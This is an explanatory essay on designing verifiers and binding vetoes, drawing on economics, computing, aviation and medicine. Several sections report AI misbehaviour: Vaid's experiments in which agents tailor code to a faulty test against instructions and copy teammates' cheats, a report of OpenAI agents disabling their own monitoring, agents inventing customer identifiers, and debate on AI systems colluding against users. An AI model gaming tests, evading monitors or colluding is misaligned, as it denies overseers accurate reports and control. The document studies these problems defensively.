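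Consulting a second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. For example, a mayor setting a bridge's budget learns nothing more by asking the steel supplier after the construction company, since both want a larger budget, but would benefit from asking a taxpayers' group. Even experts with opposite biases don't reveal everything if each speaks only once, though they may in a longer debate that allows rebuttals.

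The result about like-minded experts is compatible with Lewis's rule that several weak witnesses can add up to strong evidence, though the two seem to conflict, because his witnesses were unreliable and these experts are biased. A second witness may know something the first didn't, but a second expert with the same bias has the same reason to hide what both know. A plant and the auditor it pays are close to being like-minded experts, as are an actor and a verifier that both get more reward when output is released.

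Opposed interests between the actor and verifier help only if the verifier knows enough to find real faults. A builder can't create opposed interests simply by rewarding the verifier for each rejection, because the verifier would then get the most reward by rejecting everything.

### Planting violations to check the verifier

In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, Rahman (2012) offers a way to pay a verifier for actually checking. In an example from the 2010 working version, a restaurant owner, Ann, hires Bob to compare the cash in the till with each night's bills because she is too busy to repeat the count herself. If she pays him a fixed wage, he has no reason to count. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a shortage, or for reporting that the till balances, he can make that report every night without opening the till.

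In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly removes some money on certain nights. On those nights, she pays Bob only if he reports a shortage. On the others, she pays him only if he reports that the till balances. Bob can't be sure of getting paid unless he counts.

Suppose Ann removes money on 5% of nights and pays $100 for every correct report. Bob could then say "balanced" every night without looking and keep 95% of his pay. Rahman's scheme corrects for this by paying more for correct reports of rarer events. Ann could pay $200 when Bob catches a planted shortage and about $10.50 when he correctly reports a balanced till. He would then average about $10 a night by always giving the same answer without looking, and about $20 by counting, so he will count if skipping the work is worth less than $10 a night to him.

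If Ann planted a shortage only one night in a thousand, the reward for catching it would have to be $10,000. Rare tests take few resources to run but need large rewards or penalties to have the same effect.

Airport security uses the same method when it adds pictures of bombs to the X-ray images that inspectors see. Wolfe and colleagues' search experiments suggested that planted targets can also keep an honest checker alert, but here they are meant to give a lazy or dishonest one a reason to look. Duflo and colleagues treat their repeat readings as a substitute for planted violations, since pollution naturally varies enough that an auditor can't guess the right reading.

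The verifier must not know which cases are planted. Rahman gives the example of a worker called Friday and a monitor called Robinson. The owner usually tells Friday to work but occasionally, in secret, tells him to do nothing, and pays Robinson for correctly reporting whether Friday worked. If Friday tells Robinson what his instructions were, Robinson can collect his pay without checking. Rahman admits that the two can still collude under this scheme. Changing the payments can remove Friday's reason to volunteer the secret, but with only one worker, nothing prevents Robinson from buying it.

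A builder can plant errors to test whether a verifier approves bad output. But a deceptive verifier that recognises the planted errors will reject them and approve the real ones, so its measured false-accept rate will be misleadingly low. Planted errors should therefore come from the same source as real errors, and the actor should not know about them if it has any way to tell the verifier.

### Questioning two parties apart

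Computer scientists have a method of proof that resembles the way police often question suspects in separate rooms. Two provers, who may both be lying, make a claim. A referee with much less computing power tests it by questioning them separately, so that neither knows what the other has just said. The provers correspond to the actor, and the referee to the verifier.

Suppose the provers claim to have coloured a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. The map has four countries, each bordering the other three, so the claim is false. In each round, the referee picks a border at random and asks the first prover for the colour of the country on one side. The referee then tosses a coin to decide whether to ask the second prover about the same country or the one across the border. The answers must match if both questions are about the same country and differ if they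 are about neighbours.

A single prover who heard both questions could cheat by inventing two different colours whenever the questions were about neighbours. Separated provers can't do this, because neither knows which test is under way. To be sure their answers match when both get the same question, they have to agree on one fixed colouring in advance. Any fixed colouring of this map gives two neighbours the same colour, and sooner or later the referee will ask about them.

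On a map with m borders and no valid colouring, the provers fail each round with a probability of at least 1 ÷ (2m), whatever they planned. The four-country map has six borders, so the probability is at least 1 in 12, and the chance that they pass 53 rounds in a row is below 1%. With only four countries, the referee could just ask for the whole colouring. The method is more useful when the full answer is too long to read, because the referee needs only two colours per round, although a larger map takes more rounds.

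The referee only needs the provers to be unable to communicate once the questions begin. They don't need honest motives, separate origins or independent errors, and they may even have spent months planning the lie together. Isolation can be easier to establish than honesty when the provers are people in two rooms, but it is harder to establish when they are programs that share a network, a log file or a memory.

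### Narrowing a dispute to one step

A referee can also let the parties communicate, if at least one of them is willing to expose the other. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum call this refereed delegation of computation in *Two 1-Round Protocols for Delegation of Computation* (2011). A client with a weak computer sends the same job to two or more powerful servers. The client is guaranteed the correct answer as long as at least one server is honest, even without knowing which.

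Their 2011 protocol needs only one round of messages and covers a particular class of computations. A slower method with many rounds is easier to follow. It relies on a program running as a long series of small steps, each of which changes the machine's memory in a fixed way.

1. The client gives both servers the same program and input, so they agree on the starting point.
2. If their final answers match, the client accepts. One server is honest, so the shared answer must be correct.
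3. If the answers differ, the referee asks each server what its memory contained halfway through.
4. If the two agree about the halfway point, the first disagreement comes in the second half. If they differ there, it comes in the first half.
5. The referee keeps halving the disputed part until a single step remains, where the servers agree about the memory before the step and disagree about it afterwards.
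6. The referee carries out that step and rejects the answer of the server that got it wrong.

Suppose two clerks add up eight invoices for $12, $7, $30, $5, $21, $9, $14 and $2. Clerk A says the total is $100 and Clerk B says it is $110. The referee asks for running totals.

| Running total after | Clerk A | Clerk B | Where the dispute must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice 8 | $100 | $110 | Invoices 1 to 8 |
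| Invoice 4 | $54 | $54 | Invoices 5 to 8 |
| Invoice 6 | $84 | $94 | Invoices 5 and 6 |
| Invoice 5 | $75 | $75 | Invoice 6 |

The referee now adds invoice 6, which is for $9, to $75 and gets $84, so Clerk B is wrong. B could also have lied about the total after invoice 4, but that would only have moved the search to the first four invoices, where B would have had to defend a different wrong addition.

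The number of questions grows very slowly. Three were enough for eight invoices, 20 are enough for a million steps, and 40 for a trillion. The contents of a computer's memory may be too large to send each time, so each server sends a short fingerprint, calculated so that nobody can feasibly find two different contents with the same one. At the last step, the servers reveal only the few values that the step uses and prove that these belong to the fingerprint they agreed on.

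*Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), the later journal paper by Canetti and colleagues, describes a prototype called Quin that does this for ordinary Windows programs. In tests on live cloud servers, Quin was efficient enough to be practical for both the servers and the client.

The guarantee depends on at least one server being honest. If both are dishonest and give the same wrong answer, the client accepts it without a dispute. If they give different wrong answers, the referee catches one and may then accept the other. Dishonesty can also be correlated, just as errors can. If anyone who can corrupt one server can also corrupt the other, the second adds little protection against dishonesty, so a builder should ask who owns and maintains the two servers and who could bribe the operators of both.

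The referee must also be able to check the disputed step. Both servers have to follow exactly the same procedure, or they could disagree even when both are honest. Even then, the referee learns only that a server ran the program correctly, not whether it was the right program to run. A dispute about whether a contract is fair has no agreed list of steps. Two rival reviewers could still narrow it to one clause, which would save the referee from reading the other 80 pages, but the referee would have to judge whether that clause is fair. The contract might also be unfair because of how several harmless-looking clauses combine.

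The method extends beyond exact calculations. *Refereed Learning* (2025) applies it to judging the quality of models whose inner workings the user can't see. With two powerful, competing provers, one of them honest, a user can assess the models much more accurately and with much less work.

### Can a builder keep AI systems from colluding?

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, the engineer Eric Drexler argues that a similar arrangement could make advanced AI useful even if nobody can trust any single system. He considers systems that answer questions better than people can, some of which might lie, and other systems that criticise the answers. The usual objection is that the systems would all collude against their users. Drexler replies that collusion depends on conditions that a builder can choose.

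He argues that collusion is easier among a few similar systems that communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly and know these things about one another. It is harder among many systems with different histories and opposing objectives, especially if they receive information only through limited channels and make each decision only once. It is also harder if a single defector can spoil the plan. A verifier with a veto can do that even when paired with a single actor, since the actor can't release anything without the verifier's approval.

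Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superhuman AI could destroy humanity, objected to the argument in an online discussion. He sees "a certain hubris" in believing that people could keep 20 systems far more intelligent than themselves from cooperating if all 20 would do better by cooperating than by betraying one another. The systems might think of a strategy that their designers missed, or recognise that cooperation suits them all.

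Drexler answered that this was a claim about "smart entities" in general, and that ruling out every possible arrangement would take something like a theorem. He claims only that some arrangements resist collusion, so an example of one that fails doesn't refute him. He also rejects the picture of 20 minds with their own plans, because a system can be extremely good at a limited task, such as finding faults in an engineering design, without having lasting goals.

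Yudkowsky accepted that some possible set of 20 superintelligences would contain a defector, but he doubted that present training methods could reliably produce such a set. He also thought it dangerous to build systems that look for each other's deceptions, because they would have to reason about minds and deception. He would prefer one system that thinks only about a narrow engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it thinks about anything else.

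Drexler is right that collusion isn't inevitable, but a builder has to know that this particular actor and verifier won't collude, and Drexler's list describes only tendencies. Suppose any one of five verifiers can stop a bad output, and each has a 20% chance of colluding with the actor. All five will collude about 0.03% of the time if those chances are independent, but 20% of the time if the verifiers always make the same choice. Yudkowsky's objection is in effect that highly intelligent systems with a common interest will make the same choice, however different they look.

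Drexler concedes part of this for copies of one model, which give the same deceptive answer to the same question and might support each other's deceptions on different questions. He says a builder must therefore sometimes treat them as a single source. Limiting what the copies can tell each other still helps if the deception depends on new information.

Another participant questioned whether larger numbers help, since dictators keep their inner circles small to make them easier to control. The answer depends on how many conspirators a plot needs. A coup can succeed with a large enough faction, so a bigger circle gives plotters more people to recruit. But if a single veto can stop a scheme, everyone has to join it, and each additional member makes it easier to stop.

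### Cheating that spreads without a plan

AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little human direction, can also undermine a verifier without agreeing to do so. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments that tested whether cheating passes from one agent to another. The experiments used 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Each agent had to write a program that would pass a set of tests, but one test expected a wrong answer, so correct programs failed. The instructions forbade tailoring a program to the tests. An honest agent could submit correct work that failed or report the faulty test.

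Vaid found that 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. When agents worked in teams with a shared record of what teammates had submitted and whether the tests had accepted it, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. The main cause appeared to be a sentence telling agents that code would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests. In a separate comparison, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading that sentence, while 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated without it.

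Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Both groups used the same model and rule. Testing one of these agents alone would have given an error rate that no longer applied once the agent joined a team.

Rejecting cheats may not stop other agents from cheating if they can still see the rejected work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one also cheated. A less careful verifier would approve some of those new cheats. Suppose a verifier with the acceptance rates from the running example checks agents whose outputs are all correct unless they cheat. If the share of cheats rises from 7% to 34%, the accuracy of released outputs falls from 99% to 95%, even though the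 verifier's acceptance rates stay the same.

Vaid considers two explanations for why agents copy an accepted cheat. They may take the acceptance as permission, or they may learn from it that the method works. Both probably contribute. Agents copied the same cheat much more often when the record labelled it accepted. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, but permission alone doesn't explain why most agents still copied it.

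Warnings were less effective once the record listed the cheat as having passed the tests. When an honest agent posted a message in the team chat naming the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if it was listed as having passed.

In networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one cheat and let each agent see the unlabelled work of six neighbours. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, it rose only to 12%. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, however, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

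These agents copied a shortcut and didn't plot against anyone, so we can't tell from these experiments what far more capable systems would do. But the experiments are relevant to Drexler's conditions, because a team of identical agents with a shared record, a natural way to organise work, has the similarity and free communication he warns against. Using different models may help. Claude Opus 5.5 saw a teammate's accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. But Vaid ran the first 14 experiments, including the networks, with a single model, and cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's. A builder can't assume that a model that resists copying cheats in one setting will do so in another.

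Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record might stop agents from learning from them, but nobody has tested that yet. Until then, a builder can give the actor a bare rejection, keep the rejected output where only the verifier and its supervisors can read it, and start each new task without the record of the last one. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, compared with 32% after an empty record.

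## Making a rejection binding

The gate formula assumes that a rejected output is never released. In practice, a manager in a hurry may release it anyway, or the actor may read the objection and carry on, which makes the verdict only advisory. If this happens to a random fifth of the rejected outputs in the running example, the pair releases about 64 correct outputs and 8 wrong ones per 100 cases, and released accuracy falls from about 95% to 88%.

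Most rejected outputs are wrong, so a leak raises the false-accept rate much more than the true-accept rate. If a share r of rejected outputs gets out, the rates become:

effective true-accept rate = t + r(1 − t)

effective false-accept rate = f + r(1 − f)

If 20% of rejections leak (r = 20%), the true-accept rate rises from 90% to 92%, but the false-accept rate rises from 10% to 28%, so the likelihood ratio drops from 9 to about 3.3. A better verifier can't fully make up for this, because the ratio can never exceed 1 ÷ r. At this leak rate, even a perfect verifier can't raise the share of accepted outputs that are correct above 92% for the 70% actor. To keep that share at 95%, the pair in the running example can leak only about 1.2% of its rejections.

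People who override a rejection usually believe they have found one of the verifier's mistakes, so they don't release rejected outputs at random. But there are only 7 correct outputs for every 27 wrong ones among those rejected. For 95% of the outputs they release to be correct, they would have to be about 73 times as likely to release a correct output as a wrong one, while the verifier is only 9 times as likely to accept a correct output as a wrong one.

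### What a binding veto requires

First, every output has to pass through the gate. If a tenth of the outputs in the running example take another route, such as an emergency procedure or direct access to the payment system, the accuracy of released outputs falls to 92%. That figure assumes the actor doesn't choose which outputs bypass the gate, but a dishonest actor would send its worst ones that way.

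The gate must also release exactly what the verifier approved. A clerk who can edit a payment after approval could get a harmless one approved and then change it to anything. The simplest protection is for the gate to keep the version the verifier examined and send that version itself, rather than give the actor permission to send. Each approval should work only once, or the clerk could send an approved payment twice.

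Third, the actor must not be able to alter the gate, which includes the verifier's instructions, the rules about which cases need approval and the record of past verdicts. An impatient clerk who can change the limit above which payments need a second approval can raise it instead of persuading someone to approve a payment. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its AI agents had weakened their own monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

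If a verifier crashes, runs out of time or returns an answer that nobody can interpret, the system has to treat the output as rejected. Otherwise, anyone who can overload the verifier can get past it. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents under a rule with a similar weakness. When the verifier had rejected three proposals in one turn, the system carried out the last one by default so that the task could continue. This happened in 28 of 1,980 episodes, and only one of the 28 succeeded.

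The system needs some way to override the verifier, because some rejections are mistakes, and people with no official way to make exceptions will often invent their own. But overrides should be rare, and someone other than the actor should make them, because a rejection doesn't bind an actor that can override it. Each override should also be recorded, so the builder can check later how many were right. If most were, the verifier needs repair.

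### Separation of duty and the two keys

Accountants call the underlying principle separation of duty, which means that no one person should control every step of a transaction. In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson turned it into a set of rules for computer systems. In the Clark–Wilson model, people can change protected data only through approved programs, and the system keeps a list of who may run which program on which data. Each program logs enough information to reconstruct what happened. Only the person who certifies a program can change the list of its users, and that person may not run it.

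These rules meet several of the requirements. The programs are the only way to reach the data, so there is no unguarded route to it. Users can't edit the list, so they can't give themselves new powers.

The separation can apply to each transaction instead of each job. A clerk may prepare some payment vouchers and issue cheques for others, as long as nobody issues a cheque for a voucher they prepared. A small office can therefore separate duties without hiring a full-time checker. The same arrangement would let two AI models take turns as actor and verifier. It would divide authority between them but wouldn't stop them from making the same errors.

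The launch procedure for American Minuteman missiles enforces a similar separation physically. Two officers must each confirm that a launch order is valid by comparing its code with one sealed in a safe. The safe has two locks, and each officer can open only one. They must then turn two keys at the same time, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both. A crew in another launch centre must do the same, so a launch takes four keys, and any officer can refuse by not turning theirs.

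The US Air Force also requires each member of such a pair to know the task well enough to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised step by the other. Without that knowledge, the second officer would turn the key whenever the first one did. But even a competent crew checks only that the order is authentic. The president's decision to launch, the most consequential in the chain, has no verifier because nobody else has to agree with it.

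### Copilots who could only advise

An airliner also has two trained people at the controls, but either can fly it alone, so neither has a veto. In March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately crashed the aircraft. Many aviation authorities and airlines then required two people in the cockpit at all times, with a flight attendant standing in for an absent pilot. The attendant could open the door or call for help but couldn't block the remaining pilot's commands. German airlines had dropped the rule by 2017.

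On an ordinary flight, one pilot flies while the other monitors and speaks up about errors. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) covers 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which investigators had cited the crew's actions. It identifies 302 errors, 70 of which were failures to monitor or challenge another crew member. At least one such failure occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents, and 53 of the 70 let through an error that the board had named as a cause. In 19 accidents, such a failure followed the last causal error, often when the crew still had a final chance to prevent the accident.

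The study includes only flights that ended badly, so its figures don't measure how often monitoring fails in general. It leaves out flights on which a colleague's challenge prevented an accident. Judging a verifier only by the wrong outputs it released would have the same flaw.

Crews left 28 of 51 bad tactical decisions unchallenged, such as continuing a landing that should have been abandoned, but only 11 of 73 procedural errors. The NTSB suggests that a junior pilot may be unsure the captain's decision is wrong, and may worry that questioning it will seem like a challenge to the captain's authority. It adds that many of these errors were failures to act, which give no clear signal that it is time to speak, so the other pilot may wait, hoping the captain will correct the error soon.

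A crew that is unsure about a landing can usually go around safely, which means climbing away and trying again. Captains wrongly failed to go around 16 times, in 10 of the accidents. The records couldn't show whether the other pilot had missed an error or had noticed it and said nothing. A pilot who missed the error needs to become a better verifier, while one who noticed it and said nothing needs more power to act.

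A verifier can notice a problem and object in time, yet still fail to stop the actor. *Pilot Error in Air Carrier Mishaps* (Baker, Qiang and colleagues, 2008) describes a copilot who twice urged the captain to go around. The captain ignored him and landed hard.

The NTSB recommended compulsory training in crew resource management, which teaches crews to communicate, question decisions and use one another's knowledge. It also wanted pilots to practise challenging a colleague's errors in a simulator, and suggested having the flying pilot make some on purpose. Baker and colleagues later found that mishaps involving poor crew interaction fell from 2.8 per 10 million flights in 1983–87 to 0.9 in 1998–2002. They think the emphasis on this training is a likely reason. But their rates imply only about nine such mishaps in the first period and five in the second, and cockpit technology improved over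 the same years. The overall mishap rate stayed about the same because mishaps without pilot error became more common.

Regulators have since made the monitoring role more explicit. In 2003, the FAA, which regulates American aviation, promoted the name "pilot monitoring" to replace "pilot not flying". The FAA's *Pilot monitoring* (2013) rule makes the duties mandatory, and airlines had to comply by March 2019. Monitoring failures continued after the name changed, including in the crashes of Colgan Air 3407, Air France 447 and Asiana 214. *Airplane State Awareness*, an industry training recommendation, goes further by telling the monitoring pilot to move from speaking up to intervening directly. This is closer to a veto, at the risk of the two pilots fighting over the controls.

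### A controller that enforces the verdict

Software can enforce a verifier's verdict without requiring anyone to challenge a superior. Many AI agents use a pattern called ReAct, in which a language model alternates between reasoning and using tools until it decides it has finished. Nothing outside this loop can reject its answer. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) proposes adding verifiers and a controller, an ordinary program that determines which step runs next. If a verifier rejects a step, the controller doesn't run the next one, so the agent can't proceed.

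The design has three levels: the original request, the plan for meeting it and the individual steps. Each level has its own verifier, so a rejection shows where the fault arose. Programmed checks that take little compute run first, for instance to confirm that an answer is of the right type. A language model then judges what those checks can't, such as whether the evidence supports the answer. Each level allows a limited number of rejections. Once a level reaches its limit, the system gives no answer and reports which level failed.

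Afoud and Wu tested part of the design in 47 runs, using a small model with 8 billion parameters and five questions that each required several linked facts. Without verification, the agents never answered and kept going until they hit a limit on steps or on the text the provider would process. With programmed checks and no planning stage, the agent answered four of the five questions correctly and declined to answer the fifth. A second run of each question gave the same result.

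The pilot shows that such an agent can stop and decline, which is useful. It doesn't show that the verifiers block convincing mistakes, because no agent gave a wrong final answer. The improved agents also had loop controls, including one that blocked identical repeated actions, and Afoud and Wu acknowledge that this control alone might have prevented the endless runs. They haven't yet built the verifier for the plan or the system's new memory. The missing verifier probably mattered, because agents that followed a plan did much worse, and one plan failed because of a faulty link between steps that had each passed their own checks.

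Nor did the pilot compare a binding verdict with the same verdict given as advice. A hospital trial comes closer to that comparison.

### When doctors could no longer ignore the warning

Warfarin, which prevents blood clots, is much more likely to cause bleeding if a patient also takes the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. At two hospitals in Philadelphia, pharmacists phoned to warn clinicians who had ordered both drugs, but some continued to prescribe the combination. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial that randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians either to this system or to one in which the computer blocked the second order. Clinicians could override the block by calling the pharmacy or by stating that the patient needed the antibiotic to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia.

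Clinicians dropped the order after 57% of the blocks, compared with 13.5% of cases in the group that got advice by phone. Timing may explain some of the difference, since the block appeared at the moment of ordering and the call came afterwards. The block became less effective after the first three months, perhaps because clinicians had grown used to it.

The trial measured only whether clinicians complied. Some patients needed the blocked drug. One waited three days for the antibiotic, a critically ill patient didn't get it as a preventive treatment, and two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three. Their records showed no specific harm from the delays, but the hospital's ethics board ended the trial early. The board had initially questioned whether it was ethical to deny the other group the block. Strom and Schinnar say the trial can't show whether preventing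 the dangerous combination was worth the delays, because nobody had checked how patients who received both drugs fared.

### What a veto costs

Those delays mattered because a patient who needs a drug isn't safe without it. When withholding an output does as much harm as releasing a wrong one, the pair in the running example does worse than the actor alone. A veto is most useful where stopping does little harm, as when a bank holds a payment or a protection system shuts down a reactor.

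A safe state may also last only a limited time. An aircraft can circle while the crew works on a problem, but only until the fuel runs out. In one of the accidents the NTSB studied, the captain failed to relate the remaining fuel to the distance from the airport, and the first officer didn't raise the danger in time. A builder should find out how long the system can wait safely and make sure someone with authority can review a rejection before that time is up. In the Philadelphia hospitals, for example, a pharmacist could have followed up every blocked order within an hour to ask whether the patient still needed the drug.

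If no safe state exists, the builder may be able to create one. A delivery robot could slow down and pull over instead of freezing in the road. An agent that manages files could move them to a holding folder before deleting them, so that a late rejection can still stop the deletion. If the builder can't create a safe state, the verifier has to approve a plan and its fallbacks before the actor starts.

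Checking also uses time and computing power. Sah and colleagues ran 2,970 simulated customer-service episodes, involving airline bookings and shop orders, with two small open models. In some episodes, a verifier examined each action before it took effect. Agents with a verifier made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls as agents without one, and processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text. The researchers call this overhead the "verifier tax", but the verifier accounts for only part of it, because the agents with a verifier also had a separate planning stage.

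The safety benefit was small. An episode counted as a safe success only if the agent completed the task and followed rules such as confirming the customer's identity. Safe successes ranged from 0% to 2.6% of episodes without a verifier and from 0% to 5.3% with one. In one setting, the verifier stopped 94% of the proposals that broke the rules, but the agents rarely found an acceptable alternative after a rejection.

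The 94% figure also overstates how safe the verifier was. In the same setting, the agent still completed the task while breaking a rule in about a fifth of all episodes. The rule that accepted a proposal after three rejections applied far too rarely to explain this, so the verifier must have approved most of the violations itself. Usually, the agent had invented an identifier, such as a customer or order number. Sah and colleagues suggest a programmed check that refuses any identifier that hasn't already appeared in the session. This would take almost no compute and wouldn't rely on a language model to notice invented identifiers.

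### Steering by choosing what to reject

A veto also lets a dishonest verifier choose which true reports people see, even if it can only accept or reject reports and can't write false ones. Suppose researchers submit 100 accurate studies of a drug, of which 50 find a benefit and 50 find none. If the verifier passes 45 of the first group and 5 of the second, every released study is accurate, but 90% of them find a benefit. Checking the released studies for accuracy wouldn't reveal this bias.

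The true-accept rate may not reveal a verifier's bias either. Suppose a supplier receives a tenth of a company's payments, and the verifier rejects every correct payment to that supplier but accepts all other correct payments. Its true-accept rate is 90%, the same as the honest verifier's in the running example. The bias shows only when someone measures the rate separately for each supplier.

Repeated attempts give the verifier more power over the outcome. Suppose an actor picks at random from four equally good contractors, and picks again from all four after each rejection. A verifier that secretly favours one of them can keep rejecting the others. The chance that its favourite comes up within k attempts is 1 − (3/4)ᵏ, which is 25% for one attempt, 76% for five and 94% for ten, so with enough attempts the verifier effectively chooses the contractor.

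A dishonest verifier can steer the result by rejecting proposals from contractors it dislikes. Limiting the number of rejections makes this harder, as does hiding details the verifier doesn't need, such as the contractor's name. The verifier should also have to give a specific reason for each rejection, in a form that someone else can check. But a dishonest verifier can often find a real flaw in any proposal and mention it only when it dislikes the contractor. Someone with no stake in the result should review a random sample of the rejected outputs, label each as correct or wrong, and compare the correct ones with those the verifier released. Most audits cover only released outputs, where this kind of dishonesty leaves no errors.

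## Retrying after a rejection and adding more verifiers

The pair in the running example withholds an answer in 34 of every 100 cases, and the natural response to a rejection is to let the actor try again. If every case is equally hard, each attempt has a 63% chance of releasing a correct answer and a 3% chance of releasing a wrong one. Allowing two attempts therefore raises the share of cases that get an answer to 88%, and allowing three raises it to 96%. About 95% of the released answers are correct however many attempts are allowed, so retrying doesn't reduce accuracy.

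Real cases differ in difficulty. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that Llama-3-8B, a small language model, has an average success rate of 27% per attempt on a set of 128 maths problems. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct solution 96% of the time. The figure calculated from the model's actual success rate on each problem is only 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of them.

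On a problem the actor can never solve, each retry only gives the verifier another chance to accept a wrong answer. If the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers, the probability that it accepts at least one of 20 fresh attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

Suppose the 70% actor is always right on 70 problems out of 100 and always wrong on the other 30. The table shows what happens as the actor gets more attempts.

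| Attempts allowed | Correct released per 100 | Wrong released per 100 | Withheld per 100 | Released accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.0 | 3.0 | 34.0 | 95% |
| 2 | 69.3 | 5.7 | 25.0 | 92% |
| 3 | 69.9 | 8.1 | 21.9 | 90% |
| 5 | 70.0 | 12.3 | 17.7 | 85% |
| 20 | 70.0 | 26.4 | 3.6 | 73% |

The second attempt recovers most of the correct answers that the verifier wrongly rejected. After that, nearly every new release is wrong, but coverage still rises, so someone who watched only coverage would think the pair was improving. With losses counted as before, even the second attempt is worthwhile only if a wrong release is less than about 3.3 times as bad as a withheld case.

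### The 2024 warning and what came after

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) tested whether a weak model could match a strong one on short programming problems by writing programs until one passed the tests. The problems' ordinary tests acted as the verifier, and a much larger set of tests showed which of the passing programs were correct.

Some weak models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries, because too many of their passing programs were wrong. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared. If the harm was great enough, it was best not to try at all. The cause, as in the table, was that the models solved the easy problems quickly, leaving hard ones that were more likely to yield a wrong program that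 passed.

Those models are now obsolete, but the ceiling isn't. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives an exact formula for it. If s is the chance that the verifier accepts a single attempt at a given problem, then after N fresh attempts:

chance of a correct release = released accuracy of one attempt × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

More attempts bring the second factor closer to 1 but don't change the first, which is zero on a problem the actor never solves.

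In the later paper, the best plan depends on the actor, the verifier and the budget, so the paper doesn't support a fixed limit such as five attempts. Its method uses a small labelled trial to choose a plan, and the chosen plans came within a percentage point of the best choice in hindsight. Each simple rule it tested, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. The best strictness for the verifier also changed with the number of attempts. On a set of software repairs, a verifier lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1% when the agent had only one attempt, because a rejected repair counted as a failure. The best plans used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient one for two and a stricter one for four or more.

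Stroebl and colleagues' result on weak models is compatible with the finding that stronger actors make errors that are harder to catch, because stronger actors also make fewer errors. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* found that ordinary tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Suppose an actor with the first rate is right 10% of the time, an actor with the second is right 90% of the time, and the tests pass every correct program. About 12% of the weak actor's passing programs are then wrong, compared with 3% of the strong actor's.

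### When the actor learns from rejections

The arithmetic so far assumes that the actor starts each attempt from scratch. But builders often tell the actor why the verifier rejected its answer. This can help the actor correct a real mistake, but it also reveals what the verifier looks for. An actor that can't solve the problem may respond by removing whatever the verifier objected to without fixing the underlying error.

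Suppose the verifier explains each rejection, and each explanation makes the actor's next wrong answer more convincing, so that the verifier accepts the first with a probability of 10%, the second with 20%, and so on up to 50% for the fifth. The chance that it accepts at least one of the five is 85%, compared with 41% for five fresh attempts at 10% each. This can happen even if the actor doesn't intend to deceive anyone, because an actor that revises its answer until the objections stop may end up with an error the verifier misses.

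Training an actor against a verifier extends this search over many problems. Suppose an honest attempt at a problem is right 20% of the time. The verifier in the running example would accept 26% of such attempts, counting its mistakes. If the actor finds a trick in the verifier's blind spot, the verifier will accept it nearly every time, so training that rewards acceptance favours the trick by almost four to one. Stroebl and colleagues warned that models trained this way could learn to exploit the verifier instead of solving the task.

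As a precaution, the builder can use two verifiers, one that gives the actor feedback and another whose verdicts never reach the actor during revision or training. The builder should measure the second verifier's false-accept rate on revised answers, since the rate may be much lower on first attempts. If the gap between the two verifiers' acceptance rates widens as revision continues, that is a sign that the actor is learning to satisfy the first one.

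### Retrying at the mathematical olympiad

The most impressive results from retrying come from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) used one language model as both solver and verifier.

1. The model writes a solution, then reviews and improves it.
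2. Acting as verifier, it checks every step and lists the problems it finds. It separates critical errors from gaps in the justification.
3. It can review this list and delete objections that are mistaken.
4. It revises the solution, and the verifier checks it again.
5. The system accepts a solution only if it passes the verifier five times. It gives up if serious faults keep appearing.

The procedure solved five of the six problems with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. The same models had scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% of the available points in a test by MathArena, a project that evaluates models on new competitions. In that test, each model wrote 32 solutions per problem and chose its best for human graders to mark, so a single attempt would probably have scored lower.

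Huang and Yang published the olympiad proofs in full but name no outside grader. Better evidence comes from a university competition held after they released their code. MathArena itself ran the procedure with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the procedure scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for the model alone. That score would have placed third among 434 human contestants.

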